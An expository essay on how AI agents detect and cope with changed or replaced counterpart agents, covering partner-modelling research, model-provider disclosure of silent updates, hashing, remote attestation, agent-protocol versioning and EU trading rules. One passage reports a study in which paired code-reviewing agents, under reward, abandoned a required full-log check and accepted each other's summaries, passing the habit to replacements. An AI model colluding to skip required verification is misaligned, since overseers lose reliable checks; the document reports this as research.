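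With ten people, the comparison would be uncertain even without these contradictions. If the ± figures are standard errors, the gap of 1.7 rounds is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The paper also doesn't name the models. It does support the claim that a language model given the full history can adjust within a few rounds when the switch shows in its opponent's moves. This doesn't prove that the model recognised a switch, because tit-for-tat also responds to a defection after one round, without modelling its opponent.

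An agent can also recognise that its partner has changed strategy but not change its own plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. Suppose an agent is going to fetch plates while its partner chops onions, and the partner then goes for the plates too. The agent may correctly infer what its partner is doing but still fetch the plates, leaving nobody to chop. The researchers call this the belief–action gap and measure it as the share of decisions in which an agent correctly judges its partner's task but pursues one that doesn't complement it.

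The agent BayesBeliefAgent keeps a probability for each task its partner might be doing and updates these probabilities with each move. Before each update, it checks how likely the partner's latest moves were under the task it currently considers most probable. If they were very unlikely and the agent had been confident in its estimate, it drops what it is doing and makes a new plan. It checks before updating because the update may shift its belief to a task that explains the moves well, and they would then no longer look unlikely.

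This narrowed the gap between belief and action. It didn't necessarily raise the score, because simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could earn about the same reward. But those rules needed more than 100 new plans per episode, roughly a hundred times as many as BayesBeliefAgent. The main benefit is therefore less replanning, which matters when every new plan requires a call to a large model.

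How much weight to give recent behaviour is a separate choice. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, give a language model an estimate of its opponent's style of play that combines two beliefs, one based on all past games and one on the last ten:

belief = 0.85 × (all games) + 0.15 × (last ten games)

These weights are meant as a compromise that favours stability, and one test has the opponent change style in the twentieth game. If, ten games after a switch, the recent belief assigns 100% to the new style but the belief based on all games still assigns 100% to the old one, the combined estimate gives the new style only 15%. The language model also receives the estimate's changes over the past few games, so it could detect the trend before the new style becomes the most likely one.

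### Replaced partners

An opponent that switches strategy usually makes different moves. A replaced partner can be harder to notice because it may keep the old name and do the same job. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested three current models, GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, in pairs of agents that checked each other's work on code. The rules required each agent to see the other's complete log before accepting its work, but the logs were too long to send. New agents refused to accept the work. After some rounds in which acceptance usually earned a reward, pairs began to accept short summaries instead of the logs.

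Cahyono then stopped the reward and wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a new agent under the same name. The new agent never accepted a summary. The agent that kept its memory still accepted them most of the time, as the table shows.

| Model | Acceptances by the agent that stayed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56% |

Before the partner was replaced, GPT-6-Luna had accepted 88% of the time and Gemini 100%, so the newcomer's behaviour did influence both models. But telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new and had no memory of earlier rounds made no difference. It still accepted 73% of the time, and none of the 146 reasons it gave for its verdicts mentioned the replacement.

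This doesn't establish that the models failed to notice. Cahyono's interpretation is that the remaining agent had come to believe that a summary was enough evidence regardless of who its partner was, which would make the announcement irrelevant to its decision. Either way, an agent may keep treating a new partner like the old one, even after an explicit notice.

If the reward continued, the newcomer often picked up the old habit. In 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, the pair accepted each other's summaries at least twice within five rounds, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new. An observer who compared the pair's behavior before the swap with its behavior five rounds later might therefore find little evidence of the replacement.

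A new agent that inherits its predecessor's records can resemble it from the start. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a model that continued from another model's history adopted some of its behaviour. When Qwen3.5-27B continued from the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, its tendency to verify its work dropped almost to the smaller model's level. The effect was weaker in web-search tasks. A supplier that replaces its agent's model but keeps the old negotiation notes might therefore partly hide the change unintentionally.

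Replacing one model in a team with a better one can temporarily lower the team's performance. *TeamTR* (2026) describes a team of three language models trained to work together. When researchers replaced the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion weights, with a newer one that had 8 billion, the team's score on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately fell by 18% and then gradually recovered. Adjusting the new model to the team on 500 sample inputs before resuming team training largely avoided the drop. Whoever replaces the model has to prepare for this adjustment, which isn't possible when one firm updates its agent without telling the other firms whose agents work with it.

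Models also differ in how they react when their partner visibly changes. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested how models follow instructions from two named speakers, one of whom meant only what the words literally said. GPT adjusted to a new speaker much as people did. Gemini carried its mistrust of one speaker over to the next, which people seldom did, and Claude treated both speakers almost alike. An agent's response to a replaced counterpart may therefore depend on the model it runs on, and an update to that model could change how well the agent copes with updates to other agents.

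### Testing a revised strategy on past opponents

Once an agent notices a change, it has to decide whether to revise its own strategy. Many language-model agents keep their strategy as written rules, which another model edits after each round of results. If several agents revise their rules at once, results become a poor guide to whether a revision helped. A good revision may seem to fail because the opponents improved too.

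OASE, short for Opponent-Aware Selective Evolution, tests each revision before adopting it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, describe the procedure:

1. After each generation of play, store a snapshot of every agent's rules.
2. Have an editing model propose four revisions to an agent's current rules.
3. Play each revision and the current rules in 64 pairs of simulated games. Both face the same stored opponents, drawn from the last eight generations, and the same random events.
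4. Consider only revisions that earn at least 0.005 more than the current rules on average. Among these, favour larger gains and rules that differ from the other agents' rules.
5. If no revision qualifies, keep the current rules.

Pairing the games removes luck that affects both versions equally. In one of the test games, it halved the variance of the estimated gain.

The researchers compared OASE with a method that revised rules directly from results, using four agents, 15 generations and 20 runs. The first game was an auction in which each bidder knew only its own value for the item, and the highest bidder won and paid its own bid. If these values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is for all four to bid 75% of their value, since none can then gain by bidding differently. The second game was Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and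 the price falls as total output rises.

| | OASE | Revision from results alone |
|---|---|---|
| Final distance from equilibrium, auction | 0.057 | 0.133 |
| Final distance from equilibrium, Cournot | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Revisions adopted per generation, auction | 0.78 | 3.98 |

With the simpler method, nearly every agent changed its rules in every generation. OASE agents changed far less often, which gave the others a steadier opponent to learn about. The researchers did not run OASE without its acceptance test, so they don't claim that fewer revisions caused the better result. An agent closer to equilibrium doesn't always earn more, because departing from equilibrium can be more profitable against opponents that bid badly.

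OASE does not detect switches, and its memory can delay its response to one. Suppose a revision would gain 0.04 per game against an opponent's new strategy but lose 0.01 against the old one. One generation after the switch, seven of the eight snapshots still hold the old strategy, so the average gain is (0.04 − 7 × 0.01)/8, or about −0.004, and OASE rejects the revision. The average rises to 0.0025 after two generations, which is still too low, and to about 0.009 after three, when OASE accepts the revision. An agent with a reliable change detector could discard the older snapshots after an alarm and adopt the revision two generations sooner, but after a false alarm it would be testing revisions against very few opponents.

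The need for snapshots is a larger obstacle outside the laboratory. OASE stores the opponents' actual rules, which the researchers had because they ran all four agents. A purchasing agent has only a record of what the supplier's agent did, so it would have to build an imitation of that agent and test revisions against it. The imitation might be wrong in situations that the record doesn't cover.

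## Disclosure and proof of which agent is running

So far, the purchasing agent has had to infer every change in the supplier's agent from its behaviour. The supplier could remove much of this work by announcing each update and proving which version is running. But a supplier that rents a language model can announce only the changes it knows about, so it depends on what the model's provider discloses.

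### What model providers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) measures this disclosure with the Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026. The scorecard covers nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven services that host models from several developers. Its 29 questions for the nine companies cover matters such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety tests and the version on sale.

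One rater answered the questions from public documents, archived web pages and ordinary paid access, and linked every score to a source. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies separately, so it is unknown how closely two raters would have agreed. The researchers searched for counterexamples before recording that no company met a criterion, so those findings are probably more reliable than the scores in borderline cases.

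| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that keeps a customer on one exact version | 5 |
| Publishes a map from general names to dated versions | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets an outsider verify that the served system is the tested one | 0 |

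OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't connect these names to gpt-5-2025-08-07, a version customers can request. Even if the names matched, customers would have to trust OpenAI that the weights, instructions and filters behind the name were the ones it had tested. Anthropic is the only company that names the version it tested, but it gets only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability results for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest scores across several internal versions.

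A model's general name can stay the same through many updates. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases in nineteen months, about one every two months. It listed them in its public release notes, so an attentive customer could have followed them, but the customer's trading partners had no particular reason to look. Suppose the supplier's agent ran on deepseek-chat and each release changed its behaviour as much as the replacement did in the purchasing example. A buyer that made one offer a day would need about 88 days to detect each change, and by then DeepSeek would usually have released another.

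The same model name can also refer to different systems at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure applies default content filters that OpenAI's own service does not. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq runs the same model without disclosing the precision. A supplier that moves its agent to a cheaper host could therefore change the agent's behaviour without choosing a new model.

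Customers can test endpoints statistically, but the terms of six of the nine companies forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be used against it. Cohere had the highest score as a share of the points available to it, yet its terms explicitly forbid benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for researchers and auditors who test models in good faith.

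### What a content hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

Knight Capital could have found its faulty server by comparing the hashes of the code on all eight before the market opened.

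The host Replicate identifies each deployed version by a content hash and lets customers keep using old versions. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their sample. In their view, researchers who record the hash can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the one they tested. This works only if Replicate runs the version it names. A remote customer sees the hash and the answers but can't inspect the files, so a dishonest host could return the right hash with answers from a cheaper model.

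A hash also covers only the files that went into it. A hash of the weights would stay the same after xAI's employee edited Grok's instructions. A hash that included the instructions would change. But even with the same weights and instructions, the supplier's agent could behave differently because of its notes from the last negotiation or a new entry in its price database. The supplier could hash the notes too, but then the hash would change after every negotiation.

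A hash also doesn't measure the size of a change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions and replacing the model both produce a new hash, and the buyer can't tell which happened by comparing the old and new hashes. The buyer still has to watch whether acceptances change.

### Signed statements from trusted hardware

Some processors can provide stronger evidence of what a remote computer is running, through a procedure called remote attestation:

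1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate that others can use to check its signatures.
2. When the supplier's software starts in a protected part of the machine, the chip computes a hash of it.
3. The buyer sends a random number, so that the supplier can't answer with an old statement.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together.
5. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

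If both checks succeed, the buyer knows that a genuine chip loaded software with that hash, as long as nobody has extracted the chip's key or broken its protection. The buyer then relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the supplier's word. The buyer also needs to know which hash to expect. An auditor could examine the software and provide the hash, so the supplier would not have to show the buyer its code.

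The supplier could still run the approved software on one machine and answer the buyer from another. To prevent this, the approved software can create a key pair inside the protected area, have the chip include the public key in the signed statement, and sign every reply with the private key. If the software loads its model weights or instructions after the chip has computed the hash, the hash covers them only when the software refuses any file that doesn't match a hash written into its code.

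An agent can change strategy even when attestation works perfectly. The approved software could cooperate for 40 rounds and then defect, and the chip would sign the same hash before and after the switch. An auditor might find the rule for switching if it were written in ordinary code, but reading the code would not help if the rule were in a language model's weights, or if the model defected because of something it had just read.

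The scorecard found no public way, including attestation, for customers of any of the nine companies to verify which weights, instructions and filters are in use.

### Version numbers and notices in agent protocols

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents built by different organisations give one another tasks. Each agent has to provide an agent card, a file that lists its name, skills and network addresses. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also requires a version, such as "1.0.0", and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the same requirement. But the card has no standard field for the agent's language model, instructions or memory, and the description of the version field doesn't specify which changes need a new number, so a supplier could replace an agent's model without changing the card.

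The owner may sign the card, though the protocol doesn't require it. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. This protects against an impostor that copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the network address. Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0* that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The signature doesn't prove that the card's description is true, or that the agent at the address is the one the owner described.

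Clients may keep a copy of the card for a period set by the server. They can then check whether the card has changed using a tag based on its version number or a hash of the card. An update to the agent that changes neither leaves the tag the same. A2A can also send notifications, but these report progress on tasks.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools and data, is more explicit that a version number proves little. Under the specification of 28 July 2026, every server must answer a request for its capabilities and should include its software's name and version. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) states that the protocol does not verify this information, and that clients may use it for display, logging and debugging but should not rely on it for security or change their behaviour because of it.

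Logging could still be useful during a staged update. The Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes recommends that servers identify themselves in every result. In earlier versions, these details were exchanged once, at the start of a connection. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, successive requests can now go to any of a service's servers. If the supplier offered its agent through MCP and had updated only one of its eight servers, the buyer could sort its records by version and run a separate detector for each version. This would work only if the supplier had changed the version number.

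MCP clients can also subscribe to notices of change. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) lists four kinds, covering the available tools, prompts and resources, and the contents of particular resources. The prompts are templates that a server offers to its clients, so a supplier can rewrite its agent's private instructions without triggering a notice. None of the four covers a new model or an addition to the agent's memory. A supplier could fill this gap by voluntarily publishing a file that describes its agent's current version and letting buyers subscribe to that file.

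A notice also helps only if the software that receives it acts on it. In *MCP*, a post on the forum for the programming tool Cursor, a user reports that Cursor ignored notices about new tools until the session restarted.

### Identifiers for agents

A version number is little use unless the buyer knows which agent it belongs to and who is responsible for it. An identifier that shows whom to contact, like the one David Lauer proposed after Knight's failure for every quote, should stay the same through updates because the owner does. But keeping the same name through updates also made DeepSeek's releases easy to miss. An agent therefore needs a lasting identifier and a second one that changes with every version.

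Engineers have proposed ways to build such identifiers into existing protocols. IETF's *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism* would let an MCP server publish a signed description of itself and put the key for checking the signature in the domain name system. This would tie the description to whoever controls the domain. The proposal is an individual's draft, and the signature would be optional.

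Another draft, *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), would let A2A agents disclose some facts about themselves and withhold others. A trusted issuer, such as an auditor, combines each fact with a random number, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. The agent can later disclose one fact and its random number, and the recipient checks that they produce a hash on the list. A supplier could prove that an auditor had approved version 12 of its agent without disclosing which model the agent used. A successor has since replaced this draft.

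### Which changes should trigger disclosure

An owner that disclosed everything would have to report each new entry in an agent's memory, so any duty to disclose needs a threshold. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- A capability trigger applies when test scores shift past a set limit, the model's refusals change significantly or a new dangerous ability appears. The provider then has to repeat its full safety evaluation.
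- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a set limit. The provider then has to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part of the surrounding system, such as its instructions, filters, routing, tools or computing budget. The provider then has to record and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would have covered the edits to Grok's instructions and Anthropic's March 2026 decision to lower Claude Code's default amount of reasoning. It would help less with accidents like Anthropic's routing fault or Knight's missed server, because a firm can't disclose a change it doesn't know about. A drift trigger could catch some accidents, because it depends on measured behaviour, not on whether the provider knows the cause. But a provider might keep its answers to the fixed prompts steady while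 other answers drifted. The researchers suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving outside testers secret ones, and concede that neither would eliminate the problem.

All three triggers apply to companies that host models. They would not require the supplier to disclose a new bargaining instruction to its agent, even though that could matter more to the buyer than a new model.

Current EU law also focuses on the model. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date for regulators and for firms that build on the models. A buyer that only deals with such a firm's agent is in neither group. The Act's code of practice adds measures on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. According to Abraham and Bucknall, these frameworks often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining either word.

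The European Commission's guidelines include an indicative threshold for a substantial modification, based on the amount of computing used, but it applies mainly to further training. New instructions require no training, so an edit like the one that made Grok praise Hitler would fall far below any such threshold, however much it changed its answers.

### Tests that block an update

The firm that builds an agent on a rented model can also protect itself and its partners by testing each new version before using it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a process in which the firm writes down what the model must do, tests each kind of risk separately, and holds the update for review if any result misses its threshold. In the paper's example, at least 95% of database programs must pass their tests, every structured answer must have the right format, and no program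 may break a security rule.

Separate thresholds prevent an improvement in one area from hiding a failure in another. If a new model raises the share of correct programs from 90% to 98% but lowers the share of correctly formatted answers from 100% to 94%, the average rises from 95% to 96%. A check based on the average would accept the update, even though software that reads the answers might now fail on 6% of them.

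Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand with 25 prompts and seven Claude models. Answers that needed a strict format varied more between models than code for user logins or database queries did. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day, which the researchers took as a sign of an unannounced update. With only three to five runs per prompt, chance is an equally good explanation. A model that passes a test 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs.

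Strict thresholds have the same problem. If a model gets the format right 99% of the time and the gate requires 100 correct answers out of 100, the gate will block an unchanged model almost two times out of three. The paper leaves open how to set thresholds and how often to repeat each test.

A gate also requires the provider to let the firm stay on its old version until the new one passes. If the provider replaces the model but keeps the same name, the firm can only discover the change afterwards and move to another model.

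The supplier could use such a gate to keep its agent predictable for buyers. Before releasing a new version, it can test the agent with 1,000 simulated offers of €80. That is enough to measure an 80% acceptance rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, so the supplier would notice a fall to 60% before any buyer did. But it would block the update only if it didn't want the fall. If it had changed the agent to bargain harder, it would take the fall as confirmation that the change had worked.

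### Tested and identified algorithms in EU markets

EU financial rules already combine testing with identification. US Rule 15c3-5 focuses on order controls, while the EU's *General Organisational Requirements* also requires trading firms to have testing methods that ensure an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading.

In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator published guidance for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading firms (ESMA, 2026). *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that firms must approve, date and record every material change, and test again after each one. Material changes include any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules. This standard is much broader than a threshold based on computing power,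 and would probably cover a new instruction to a language model. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it, so it can't excuse a failure by blaming an update the provider didn't disclose.

The rules are less clear about what counts as one algorithm. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* notes that the rules refer to strategies without defining where one ends and another begins. Knight's router had two functions that behaved very differently, and a firm might reasonably have recorded them as one algorithm or as two.

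*Identification of the relevant parties*, an article in the EU's 2017 regulation on order records, requires trading venues to record which firm submitted each order, which person or algorithm made the investment decision, and which person or algorithm executed it. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) reproduces the rule that venues must keep these details available to the competent authority and provide them on request.

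Other traders don't receive the records. A regulator investigating an event like Knight's could use them to find out which algorithm had sent the orders, but the traders on the other side would have had to guess that morning. Withholding the records protects the firm's strategy from rivals but doesn't help them detect a change sooner.

### The case against full disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the extra audits and loss of flexibility that their proposals would bring. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal duties to disclose changes and repeat tests. But those duties exist mainly to protect users, whereas the parties a trading or bargaining agent deals with are often its rivals.

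The most obvious objection to disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. An agent's instructions may contain the lowest price it will accept, and a buyer that knew this price would have no reason to offer more. The supplier can avoid this by disclosing when the instructions changed but not what they say. For example, it could publish a hash of the new instructions combined with a secret random number. Instructions are often predictable, so without the random number, a buyer that knew the usual wording could hash the text with every price from €50 to €99 and see which version matched. The timing would still leak some information, since a change made the day after a rise in steel prices is easy to interpret.

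Rivals can also exploit knowing only that an agent has changed. Suppose the part costs the supplier €60 to make. With its new agent, the supplier earns an average of 0.6 × €20 = €12 from an €80 offer, but only 0.5 × €10 = €5 from a €70 offer. An immediate notice would let the buyer switch to €70. If the supplier gives no notice and the buyer takes 88 offers to detect the change, the supplier earns €616 more and the buyer loses €264. Rivals can also learn from a notice when an agent has little experience and is most worth probing.

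Because a supplier gains by staying silent about updates, buyers can't count on voluntary notices and have reason to ask for notice in the contract. A buyer that discovers a hidden update can take its orders elsewhere, as some of Knight's clients did. Where the parties are direct competitors, an agent's owner could report updates only to a regulator or an auditor, as in the EU's order records. A competitor's agent would then still have to detect the change itself.

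Notices can also be false. A supplier whose buyer has learned to bargain well might announce a new agent that doesn't exist, hoping the buyer will discard what it knows. Attestation would expose a false claim of new software but not of a new strategy. A buyer should treat an unverified notice as a reason to watch more closely, and keep its old model of the supplier until the supplier's behaviour changes.

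The same response helps with the volume of notices. A firm with 500 suppliers, each changing a component every two weeks, would receive about 36 notices a day. People would soon stop reading them, much as Knight's staff overlooked its error e-mails. Software can read them all, but relearning a supplier's behaviour after each one would waste money.

The purchasing agent can instead respond to a notice by temporarily lowering its alarm threshold. Halving its CUSUM threshold from 9.2 to 4.6 cuts the mean delay in detecting the replacement from about 88 offers to 44, and the buyer's loss from €264 to €132. It also cuts the guaranteed average gap between false alarms from 10,000 offers to about 100, so the agent should restore the old threshold if about 50 offers pass without an alarm. A notice about a corrected spelling mistake would then usually cost the buyer nothing.
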